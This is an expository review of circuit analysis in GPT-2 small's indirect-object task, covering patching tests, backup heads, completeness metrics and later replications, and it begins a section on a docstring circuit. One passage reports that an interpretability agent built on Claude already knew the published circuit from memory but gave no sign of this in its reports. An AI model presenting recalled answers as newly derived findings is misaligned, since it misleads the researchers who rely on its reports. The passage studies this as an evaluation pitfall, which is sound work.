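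### Two heads that lower the name they attend to

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit difference, also attend from END to the indirect object. In TransformerLens' notebook, the three heads with the largest positive contributions and the three with the largest negative ones all do this. Anyone who picked out heads by their attention to "Mary" would have grouped both kinds together and probably concluded that all of them help.

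The difference is in the OV circuit. Wang and colleagues repeated the copy test with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, so that a high score means the head makes the name it attends to less likely. The two heads, which they called negative name mover heads, scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. According to the TransformerLens notebook, head 10.7 raises the probability of the wrong name relative to the right one about sevenfold.

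Wang and colleagues speculate that a trained model contains heads that work against the correct answer because they help it hedge. The training loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a model that sometimes copies the wrong name might lower its average loss by making less confident predictions. The researchers didn't test this, but they found that the same two heads also push against the correct next token on repeated sequences of random tokens, while most of the ordinary name movers push towards it. Neither kind of head is therefore specific to names. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda lists open questions from the researchers, including whether the negative heads help on any text.

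### Why the name movers attend to "Mary"

A name mover would copy "John" just as readily if it attended to "John". The choice between the two names must therefore come from whatever determines where these heads attend.

An earlier head can influence a name mover through its values, keys or queries. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because the name movers seem only to copy the names they attend to. They thought the keys at the indirect object were unlikely to matter much, because that name comes early in the sentence. The causal mask makes the keys at "Mary" and the first "John" the same whichever name comes next, though this doesn't apply to the key at S2. That leaves the query, which the name mover computes at END, after the whole sentence.

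They therefore patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries. Four heads stood out: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to the indirect object. In the intact model, then, these heads reduce the name movers' attention to the subject, so the researchers called them S-inhibition heads.

From END, the S-inhibition heads attend mainly to S2, the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They weren't among the heads with a large direct effect on the logits, and their effect through the queries favours "Mary" by steering attention away from "John". Their attention pattern alone would make them look like name movers copying the wrong name, because name movers, which write the answer, also attend strongly from the last token to a name.

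TransformerLens' notebook separates the effects of attention patterns and values by patching them independently, using paired prompts that differ only in which name is at S2. For heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, patching the values has a clear effect and patching the pattern has little. The reverse is true for 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10. The result for the first three is what one would expect if these S-inhibition heads attend to S2 whichever name is there. Their pattern doesn't change with the answer, so it can't be what distinguishes "Mary" from "John". It does show where the distinguishing information is, and the next task was to find out what that information is.

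### A token signal and a position signal

Two kinds of information at S2 could steer the name movers away from the first "John". One is the name to avoid, "John", and the other is the position where it first appeared, which marks the second of the two names as the one to avoid, whatever that name is. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. In an ordinary prompt they always agree, and both reach END through the same attention to S2, so the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns could not separate them.

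The researchers separated the two signals by making them conflict. They used activation patching to replace the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with those from an altered prompt. They didn't use path patching because it wouldn't have accounted for how later name movers respond to the outputs of earlier ones.

The table shows the six combinations for the Mary and John sentence, though the results are averages over the whole dataset. The logit difference is always the logit of the original answer, "Mary", minus the logit of "John".

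| Names in the prompt that supplies the outputs | Token signal: avoid | Position signal: avoid | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … John (original) | John | second name | 3.55 |
| Alice, Bob … Bob | an unrelated name | second name | 2.45 |
| John, Mary … Mary | Mary | second name | 1.77 |
| John, Mary … John | John | first name | −0.99 |
| Bob, Alice … Bob | an unrelated name | first name | −1.96 |
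| Mary, John … Mary | Mary | first name | −3.16 |

In the third and fourth rows, the two signals conflict, and the model's preference follows the position signal both times. The model still prefers "Mary" when only the token signal is reversed, but it prefers "John" when only the position signal is reversed. With both reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it originally preferred "Mary", and the name movers attend to S1 and copy it.

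The effects are close to additive. Let $S_{pos}$ be 1 when the position signal is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and let $S_{tok}$ be 1, 0 or −1 when the token signal is correct, unrelated or reversed. Wang and colleagues fitted the results with

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{pos} + 0.99\, S_{tok}$$

The formula's average error is about 7% of the original logit difference. For the third row, it gives 2.31 − 0.99 = 1.32, while the measured value is 1.77. All six measured values are above the formula's, by between 0.14 and 0.45, so adding a constant of about 0.28 would fit them better. Such a constant would appear if the rest of the model, which still ran on the original prompt, slightly favored "Mary" independently of the S-inhibition heads.

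The distinction has held up in one later repetition. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that the best alignment to whole heads assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and the token to head 8.10.

### Where the position signal comes from

The token signal comes from the stream at S2, which starts out with the token "John" in it. The position signal is harder to explain, because the S-inhibition heads' output depends on where S1 is even though they don't attend to S1. Some earlier head must have written this information into the stream at S2, where the S-inhibition heads pick it up through their values.

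There is also a reason to expect the model to detect the repetition at S2 rather than at END. TransformerLens' notebook points out that names are hard to count from END, because a head that gives a weight of 0.3 to each "John" brings back much the same thing as a head that gives 0.6 to a single "John". At the second "John", the model only has to check whether the current token has occurred before. The notebook's patching results agree with this. Restoring the clean residual stream at one position and layer at a time has its effect at S2 in the early layers. The effect moves to END in layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are.

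Wang and colleagues next patched the paths from earlier heads at S2 to the S-inhibition heads' values, and found four heads with a significant effect. Their attention patterns split them into two pairs that path patching alone had not distinguished. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 to S1, the earlier copy of the same name. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the token after S1, which is "went" in the example sentence.

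The researchers called the first pair duplicate-token heads. The second pair looks like induction heads, which is surprising because "went" would not be a useful answer here. To check both identifications without names or grammar, they ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by an exact copy of the sequence.

- Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most from a token to its earlier copy.
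- Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after the earlier copy, and among the 20 that did most to raise the logit of the correct next token.

To find the previous-token heads that heads 5.5 and 6.9 rely on, the researchers patched the paths into the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 at the token after S1. They found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which scored highest of all heads for attending to the previous token on the random sequence. They also looked for the form of induction that works through the queries, but found no significant effect.

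### What the heads at S2 pass on

The random-token tests confirm where these heads attend, but not what they contribute to this task. The attention patterns suggest that the duplicate-token heads copy "John" from S1 to S2 and that the induction heads copy "went", but neither would explain how the S-inhibition heads get information about S1's position.

Wang and colleagues applied the same method of conflicting prompts to the duplicate-token and induction heads. They first replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which the position signal was altered. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. When they instead used outputs from prompts with a different repeated name in the same positions, the logit difference fell by less than 8% as much.

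So although the duplicate-token heads attend to "John", their contribution here hardly depends on which name it is. They and the induction heads supply a pointer to the earlier "John"'s position. The S-inhibition heads carry this pointer to END, where it enters the name movers' queries. The same tests suggest that the token signal reaches the S-inhibition heads by another route, presumably directly from the token at S2.

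In the order in which the model computes them, the main steps are:

| Heads | From | Attend to | Proposed contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | S1 | record that the token before "went" is "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads 0.1, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | write where the earlier "John" is |
| Induction heads 5.5, 6.9 | S2 | "went" | write where the earlier "John" is |
| S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | pass on the position and the name to avoid |
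| Name movers 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers 10.7, 11.10 | END | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |

The full proposal has 26 heads. The others are three weaker heads that act at S2 and eight backup heads, which take over much of the copying when researchers disable the name movers.

"Position" is a loose description of what the pointer contains. Exchanging "Mary" and "John" in the first clause changes the absolute position of S1, its distance from S2, and whether it comes before or after "and". The patching experiments don't separate these changes. In a further test, Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from prompts with longer introductions but the same distance between S1 and S2. The logit difference barely moved, from 3.56 to 3.57. This rules out absolute position, and they expected the pointer to contain relative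 distance instead. But the test also left the order of the names around "and" unchanged, and *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reported that this order was the relevant property.

### Checks the researchers left out

The evidence is stronger for heads near the logits than for earlier ones. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues tested both what the heads write and how it relates to their attention. For the heads at S2, they relied on attention patterns, behaviour on random tokens, and patching. They list several other checks they did not have time to run.

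For the duplicate-token heads, the researchers would have wanted to multiply the QK matrix by the token embeddings to see whether pairs of identical tokens get high scores. Without this test, they know that the heads attend to earlier copies, but not that the weights implement a general comparison of tokens. They would also have checked whether the OV matrix copies the part of the residual stream that encodes position. If it does, this would explain how a head that attends to "John" can pass on where "John" is and almost nothing about the name.

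*Interpretability in the Wild* did not repeat, for its induction heads, the weight analysis that had established the mechanism in small attention-only models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) has since filled part of this gap by tracing how head 4.11 feeds head 5.5 in the weights. The earlier paper also didn't investigate how an induction head, which normally raises the logit of the token it attends to, comes to supply a position that the S-inhibition heads can use. One guess, from TransformerLens' notebook, is that the model had already developed induction heads for repeated text and reused them because they respond only when a token has occurred before.

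Another weak point is that the explanation depends on the S-inhibition heads attending to S2, and Wang and colleagues say they don't understand why these heads do so. They found no earlier head with a significant effect through the queries. Through the keys, they found three more heads that help, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, and proposed that these strengthen the position signal. Two of the three would be easy to miss in a search by attention pattern, because 5.8 attends to the token after S1 with a weight of less than 0.1, and 5.9 spreads some of its attention over tokens before S1. The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 also act through the keys, but they lower the logit difference, which doesn't follow from the simple account.

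Finally, the explanation includes only attention heads, but MLPs could still transform the information along the way. Removing the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference, perhaps because later layers rely on its output to identify the tokens, as TransformerLens' notebook suggests. Removing any other single MLP does little damage, but when Wang and colleagues removed all the MLPs after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The heads in the table therefore can't complete the sentence without those MLPs. The result doesn't identify what the MLPs contribute, though, because removing eleven layers at once may disrupt much besides this task. In GPT-Neo, a model of about the same size, the MLPs seem to matter more. Arthur Conmy, one of Wang's co-authors, says in Nanda's list that GPT-Neo solves the task by composing MLPs.

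## The two-name explanation under later tests

If the name movers produce the answer, disabling them should eliminate GPT-2 small's preference between "Mary" and "John". Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that ablating heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together reduced the logit difference by only 5%. On the eight prompts in TransformerLens' notebook, head 9.9 alone accounts for more than 80% of the logit difference by direct logit attribution.

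### Backup heads

To find out what had taken over, Wang and colleagues repeated their first path-patching experiment with the name movers disabled. Heads that had mattered little before now had a large direct effect on the logits. The researchers picked the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name mover heads.

In the intact model, four of these eight heads behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John" and copies it, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses, which here means copying the second "John". Wang and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors models that still work when parts are missing.

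The backup heads contradict only part of the name mover hypothesis. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 do read from the position of "Mary" and write that name, but the model doesn't fail when they are removed.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much each backup head mattered with and without the name movers. They disabled a head by replacing its output with its output on a three-name prompt. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four that resemble name movers, mattered almost equally in both cases, so they seem to be minor name movers that work all the time. Head 10.2 fits the name "backup" better, since disabling it removed 0.05 of the logit difference when the name movers were working and 0.31 when they weren't.

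The largest change of this kind that they describe is in head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers. In the intact model, this head lowers the logit difference by 1.25, but with the name movers disabled, it raises the difference by 0.27. So the model recovers partly because this head stops counteracting the right answer.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The explanation had missed the backup heads, and it might have missed more. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of their circuit, which consists of 26 heads, each at the position where it acts. Each test runs the model with some heads mean-ablated and the MLPs left alone. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model, and $F(C)$ the average when every head outside the circuit $C$ is ablated.

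A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so that this gap is small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness can't reveal a missing alternative. Suppose a model contains two separate chains of heads and either is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one chain has a perfectly faithful circuit and half an explanation. Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires that the circuit and the model stay similar whenever the same heads are removed from both, so for every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score should be small:

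$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

In the example, let $K$ be the whole chain that the researcher found. Removing $K$ leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still answers correctly using the other chain, so the score is large.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check. Wang and colleagues first tried random subsets and then whole groups, such as all the S-inhibition heads, and the scores were small. Then they searched greedily, adding one head at a time to make the score as high as possible, where higher is worse. This search found subsets with scores as high as 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the other 87% is a coincidence). The subsets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't interpret them.

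The last test, minimality, checks that the circuit contains no idle heads. For every head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ is needed because of redundancy. If a circuit includes both chains, removing a head from one has no effect until the other chain is removed. Every head in the circuit passed, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

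Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative name movers or the weaker heads at S2. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness would therefore have chosen the smaller circuit, even though it leaves out more of the model. Removing whole groups or random subsets of heads showed that it was incomplete, but the greedy search found equally bad scores for both circuits.

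The 87% also depends on the method of ablation. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the 26 heads on a scale from 0 (all heads ablated) to 1 (the full model). With averages in place of the other heads, the circuit scored 0.96. With outputs from individual three-name prompts, it scored 0.64. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used individual prompts as well, and their figures come to about 0.61 on the same scale:

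| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Surprisingly, ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is working, but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is ablated. The original work had treated these heads as irrelevant to the task, which this result contradicts more directly than the greedy search did.

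### Repeating both names

An explanation of how a model succeeds should also help predict when it will fail. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small rules out "John" because that name occurs twice, so a prompt that repeats both names should cause errors. To test this, they added a sentence between the opening and the final clause that mentions Mary again, for example by saying that she had a good day. The control prompts used the same templates, but the added sentence mentioned John again instead.

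| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence alone does no harm. This supports the claim that the model detects repetition, but only modestly, because, as the researchers acknowledge, someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing anything about the circuit. The simple rule of removing repeated names also doesn't explain why the model still ranks the right name higher more than three quarters of the time. On these prompts, the S-inhibition heads attend to both the second "Mary" and the second "John", and Wang and colleagues didn't work out what happens next.

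### Repairing a different task

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) made a more ambitious prediction from the circuit. The study used GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family. Wang and colleagues had briefly examined this model and found that some heads that directly affect the logits don't attend to the names, which suggested that the model might work differently. Merullo and colleagues nevertheless found every type of head from the original circuit in it.

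One type of head, the negative head, had changed. In GPT-2 medium, negative head 19.1 attends only to the second "John" and lowers the logit of that name, which is the wrong answer, so it helps the model. It had the largest effect of any head in path patching. Wang and colleagues' guess that negative heads exist to hedge the model's predictions doesn't fit this head.

The second task, Colored Objects, looks very different from the first. A prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then end with a question about the pencil's colour. A solved example comes first to show that the answer should be a colour. The model always picked one of the three colours in the question, but it picked the right one only 49.6% of the time.

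Merullo and colleagues traced this task in the same way and compared the most important heads. Of the 32 heads that mattered for either task, 25 mattered for both. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, and mover heads copy a colour, much as they would copy a name. The main difference is in the middle, where three "content gatherer" heads attend from the last token to "pencil" and "color" in the question and direct the mover heads' attention to the right place, rather than away from the wrong one as the S-inhibition heads do. When the researchers blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours.

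On this task, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one, so their signal was useless or slightly harmful. If the original account is correct, a clearer signal to avoid the wrong colours should make the mover heads select the right one. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four attention heads to make the circuit behave as it does with names, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The later heads also changed as the account predicts.

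This experiment is the strongest support for the link between S-inhibition heads and name movers, because researchers found that link using a different task. The label "name mover" is too narrow, since the same heads also copy colours. The experiment was a proof of concept and tested only the last steps of the chain, not how the heads at S2 locate the earlier "John".

### What "position" means

The S-inhibition heads pass on a pointer to the first "John", but Wang and colleagues didn't work out exactly what it encodes. Kissane and colleagues found an answer using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and try to interpret each one by looking at the texts that activate it.

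Kissane and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the attention output of layer 5, which contains induction head 5.5. They then removed the features one at a time and found three whose removal noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three respond to repeated tokens but differ in whether the earlier copy came before or after the word "and". This suggested that the pointer encodes which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

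The researchers tested this without the autoencoder by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. One set of prompts had different names, an extra sentence at the start, and extra words between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". With outputs from these prompts, the model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of setting these outputs to zero. The other set changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43%.

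The first result rules out distance as the main content of the pointer, and the second makes it unlikely that the pointer simply means "the second name in the sentence". But 43% is a lot to remain after removing the word that is supposed to matter, so "alongside" may partly serve the same function, or the heads may also carry something else.

So there is a pointer, as Wang and colleagues proposed, but its main content seems to be the side of "and", not a place or a distance in the text. The attention patterns couldn't have settled this. Head 5.5 attends to the token after the first "John" whichever name comes first, and either way it looks like ordinary induction. (When John comes first, that token is "and" itself. This may be how the head gets its information, though the experiments don't test it.)

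Kissane and colleagues also compared head 5.5 with 5.1, another induction head in the same layer. On random tokens, 5.5 responds strongly to a match of a single token, while 5.1 responds mostly to matches of two or more. In the Mary and John sentence, "John" follows the word "and" the first time and a comma the second time, so only the token "John" matches. This would explain why 5.5 is in the circuit and 5.1 isn't.

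Other heads perform tasks unrelated to names. Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small perform at least two tasks. Head 10.2, one of the backup name movers, also copies digits and helps complete web addresses. The labels in the circuit therefore describe only what heads do on this kind of sentence.

### When the paired prompt hides the induction heads

The importance of a head can also depend on the prompt used to test it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues analysed this by comparing noising and denoising. With $Y$ for the logit difference, a head's effect is $N$ by noising and $D$ by denoising:

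$$N = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{clean, head corrupted}}$$

$$D = Y_{\text{corrupted, head restored}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

If a head's effect didn't depend on the rest of the model, $N$ and $D$ would be equal. Their difference, $N - D$, is the interaction effect.

With three-name prompts as the corrupted partners, name mover 9.9 has a $D$ of 2.575 and an $N$ of only 0.294. It ranks first among all 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. Its noising effect is small because the rest of the intact model makes up for its loss.

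The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads show the opposite. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but under denoising their effects are close to zero and only head 5.5 makes the top 26, in 19th place. This is because the corrupted prompt might mention Alice, Bob and Charlie, with no name repeated. Even if a restored head supplied a perfect pointer, it could only steer the name movers towards Alice or Bob, which does little to the difference between "Mary" and "John".

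Vaidvanathan and colleagues also derived what determines the size of the interaction:

$$N - D = \delta_{\text{head}}^\top\, \bar{H}\, \delta_{\text{rest}}$$

The two $\delta$ vectors are the changes in the head's output and in everything that bypasses the head when the prompt changes. $\bar{H}$ measures how curved the later computation is, meaning how far it departs from adding its inputs. If the two prompts are nearly the same, or the later layers are close to linear, the interaction is small and the two methods agree.

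With prompts that swap the two names, the noising and denoising rankings of heads in GPT-2 small are nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.92. With three-name prompts, the correlation is 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it falls to 0.15. However, all four induction heads in the circuit drop out of the top 26 when the names are swapped, including head 5.5, which ranks second under noising with three-name prompts, so swapped names are not necessarily the safer choice.

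The pointer account explains this. Swapping "Mary" and "John" throughout the prompt leaves the repeated name in the same position, so the pointer stays the same and patching it changes nothing. Wang and colleagues had seen the same thing when they changed the repeated name but not its position. A researcher who used only swapped names could conclude, even from a careful experiment, that GPT-2 small does this task without induction heads. Whether head 5.5 matters depends on which other prompt the researcher uses for comparison.

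On the whole, the interactions support the proposed chain of heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues paired each S-inhibition head with each of the nine heads supposed to supply the pointer, 36 pairs in all. In every pair, disabling one head made the other less important, as expected if the S-inhibition heads pass on what the earlier heads provide.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

All of these tests use average logit differences, and the model is right more than 99% of the time, so its mistakes hardly affect the averages. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. With the other heads mean-ablated, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit gave the right answer.

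Zhang and colleagues still found a gap when they compared errors with correct answers on which the model was equally undecided. This comparison tested the objection that the model's errors tend to be close calls, and that any approximation of the model will get some close calls wrong. Circuits found by automatic methods did somewhat better at best. They reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors under mean ablation, even though some of those methods are designed to match the model's full output, not just the right answer.

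To find what the published circuit was missing, the researchers then added other heads at particular positions, 63 in all, and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors.

| Circuit | Replacement for the other heads | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Averages | 99.3% | 14.2% |
| Extended | Averages | 98.9% | 75.1% |
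| Published | Individual three-name prompts | 91.4% | 40.9% |
| Extended | Individual three-name prompts | 97.7% | 60.9% |

Random additions of similar structure reached at most 41.3% on the errors with averages, and adding a constant preference for the subject's name reached 20.4%. So the extended circuit makes mistakes on the same prompts as the full model, rather than just making more of them.

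With averages, the extension reproduced 137 errors that the published circuit had missed, and Zhang and colleagues traced these to two causes. One is the object that changes hands. The researchers replaced what the added heads read at the object's position with what they read there when the prompt said "snack" instead of the original word, such as "bone", and 107 of the 137 answers became correct. Much of this effect goes through the S-inhibition heads, since 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared when the researchers held those heads' outputs fixed. On some prompts, then, the object can change which name the model outputs by changing what the S-inhibition heads write. This conflicts with the original algorithm, which finds the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the other, whatever the object is.

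The other cause is the representation of the right name. Five heads in the first layer act at the position of "Mary" and change the keys that the name movers compare with their queries. Giving the published circuit these altered keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. The name movers then attended less to the right name, and a negative name mover attended to it more. Wang and colleagues had set these keys aside as unlikely to matter, an assumption that works for the average prompt but fails for some of the errors.

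Both causes act through heads already in the circuit, so these results don't overturn the roles of the S-inhibition heads and name movers. They do show that the published account leaves out inputs that sometimes determine the answer. That account explains how GPT-2 small usually gets this task right but very little about its errors on particular sentences.

### Weaker heads in Gemma-3-4B

GPT-2 medium has the same design as GPT-2 small, so finding the same kinds of heads there is weak evidence about other models. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) tried the task on Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter Google model, as a side experiment in *Test, then Route*, a study of how models follow if-then rules. They looked for heads that bring the difference between the two names to the last token, and patched each one between prompts in which the names had swapped roles.

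The strongest head accounted for only 0.27 of the swing in logit difference between the two prompts. Three of the top ten heads had a copy score of zero, so they don't seem to be name movers in the original sense. Thavarasa and Sukumar conclude that Gemma-3-4B spreads the task over many heads.

A weak result for single heads isn't enough to establish this, because noising also makes head 9.9 in GPT-2 small look minor, even though it is the largest name mover there. The copy scores are better evidence, since they don't depend on how other heads respond. The researchers call their comparison with if-then rules "suggestive, not decisive". They didn't trace the earlier steps, so their work doesn't show whether Gemma has counterparts to the S-inhibition heads and the pointer.

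### Interpretability agents that already know the answer

Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe this circuit as the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, and as the most common benchmark for methods that locate important components. Researchers now build agents, language models that plan and run interpretability experiments themselves. An obvious way to evaluate an agent is to see whether it rediscovers a published explanation, but the circuit's prominence has become a problem for this kind of test.

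Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model. Given 20 prompts and a list of the components in a circuit, the agent had to work out what each component does. It could look at attention patterns, patch activations, project activations onto the vocabulary and write new prompts. It used these tools 6,382 times across six tasks from earlier papers, and its explanations often matched the published ones. A simpler system, in which Claude was given one fixed batch of results and answered immediately, did about as well.

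The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about this circuit, without giving it any experimental results. It listed the groups of heads by layer and number, and correctly included name movers 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 and all four S-inhibition heads, though it added a few wrong heads elsewhere. It had given no sign during the experiments that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the published names for the heads, so a reader of its reports would have had little reason to suspect that it knew the circuit.

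Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled versions of the same results. When the scrambled share was above 70%, both systems did much worse, so they were using the evidence at least to some extent, not just memory. With less noise they did about as well as before, which could mean either that they were relying on memory or that the results were still readable. A match with the published circuit is therefore poor evidence both that an agent can form a good hypothesis from attention patterns and that the circuit is right.

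Haklay and colleagues also tried a test that doesn't rely on anyone's description of the heads. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should change the model's predictions very little. They swapped the QK and OV weights of every pair of heads in the circuit and used the changes in predictions to score how well different groupings put interchangeable heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published groups scored 0.21, against −0.28 for random groups of similar sizes. By this measure, the heads that Wang and colleagues grouped together tend to be interchangeable, but the boundaries between the groups are not sharp.

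## Python docstrings: following information through intermediate positions

The MLPs are one of the largest gaps in the explanation of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, avoided this difficulty by studying a model without MLPs. It has four layers of eight attention heads, and Neel Nanda trained it on ordinary text and Python code. After the embedding step, only attention heads can change the residual stream, so an account of the heads doesn't leave out any other kind of component.

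To find a task, the researchers looked for places in Python code where this model did much better than a similar model with three layers. The clearest were in docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write at the top of a function. In one common format, each line of the docstring has the word "param" followed by the name of one of the function's arguments (its inputs), in the same order as in the function's definition. A test prompt looks something like this, with random words for the arguments and descriptions:

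```python
def f(self, node, color, load, size, files, last):
    """update the table

    :param load: river stone
    :param size: paper green
    :param
```

The next token should be "files", because the previous line described "size", and "files" comes after "size" in the definition.

### Three ways to get the same answer

On shorter prompts, without "node" and "color", the model predicts "files" about 75% of the time. Before investigating how, Heimersheim and Janiak listed three algorithms that would work:

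- **Follow the order.** Take the argument from the previous docstring line, find it in the definition, and predict the argument after it.
- **Count lines.** On the third "param" line, predict the third argument.
- **Suppress used names.** Consider every argument in the definition, rule out those that have occurred twice, and prefer the earliest of the rest.

On the short prompt, all three predict "files". The researchers were fairly sure that the model uses at least the first two to some degree, which surprised them because either would be enough. This redundancy would have made the experiments hard to interpret, since if the researchers disrupted the heads that follow the order, the model might still find the answer by counting lines.

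The researchers therefore added arguments to the definition. With "node" and "color" at the front of the argument list, counting lines gives "load" (not counting "self"), and suppressing names already used gives "node". Following the order of the arguments is the only method that still gives "files".

The longer prompts are harder for the model. It picks the right argument 56% of the time, against 17% by chance, and the average logit difference between the correct name and the highest-scoring wrong name is only 0.5. The researchers checked again which wrong name scored highest after every intervention. A difference of 0.5 corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favor of the correct name over that wrong name, compared with about 35 to 1 for GPT-2 small in the two-name task.

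### Three corruptions, traced layer by layer

Heimersheim and Janiak made three corrupted versions of each prompt, each replacing different argument names with random words. They then copied activations from the corrupted run into the clean run and looked for a fall in the logit difference. For each corruption, they first patched the residual stream at one position and layer at a time to locate the information that the corruption had removed. Then they patched the output of each head at each position to find which heads had moved that information. Finally, they looked at those heads' attention patterns to see which positions the heads had read it from. The results are averages over 50 prompts.

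The first corruption replaces "files" in the definition, which is the only place where the answer appears. Up to the start of layer 3, patching the stream at the position of "files" destroys the model's performance. After layer 3, patching has an effect only at the final "param", so some head in layer 3, the last layer, must move the name there.

Patching identified heads 3.0 and 3.6. From the final "param", both attend to all the argument names, but about twice as much to "files" as to the others, which fits the small logit difference. The researchers called them argument mover heads because they copy the argument's name, much as the name movers in GPT-2 small copy a person's name. No later head can use or compensate for their output, so patching them measures their direct effect on the answer.

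Head 2.3 also writes a little useful information at the final "param". It attends to all the arguments in the definition without favouring the right one, so it may help the model choose an argument over some other word, but it can't be selecting "files".

To find out why the argument movers attend most to "files", the researchers used a second corruption, which replaced "load" and "size" in the definition but left them in the docstring. Changing "load" had only a small effect, so the model relies mainly on "size". At first the important information is at the position of "size". After layer 1 it is mostly at the comma that follows, and after layer 2 it is at the position of "files".

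Head 1.4's attention pattern shows that it reads from "size", and it writes to the comma. Head 2.0 then reads from the comma and writes to the position of "files". Heimersheim and Janiak called both fuzzy previous-token heads because they attend to the last few tokens rather than exactly one token back. Together, the heads record at the position of "files" that the previous argument is "size".

The third corruption replaces "load" and "size" in the docstring. This time, replacing "load" makes no difference. The identity of "size" moves straight to the final "param" in layer 1, again through head 1.4. At the final "param", this head attends to the docstring's "size", the token that followed the previous "param", as an induction head would.

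The table shows which position the model relies on for each piece of information at each stage:

| Information | Before layer 1 | Before layer 2 | Before layer 3 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "files" in the definition | "files" | "files" | "files" | final "param" |
| "size" in the definition | "size" | mostly the comma after "size" | "files" | final "param" |
| "size" in the docstring | "size" | final "param" | final "param" | final "param" |

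### A token's label and what its position holds

Before layer 3, the final "param" holds the identity of "size" as the last argument described, and the position of "files" holds it as the argument that came before. If the argument movers' QK circuit gives a high score when the two match, these heads will attend from the final "param" to "files".

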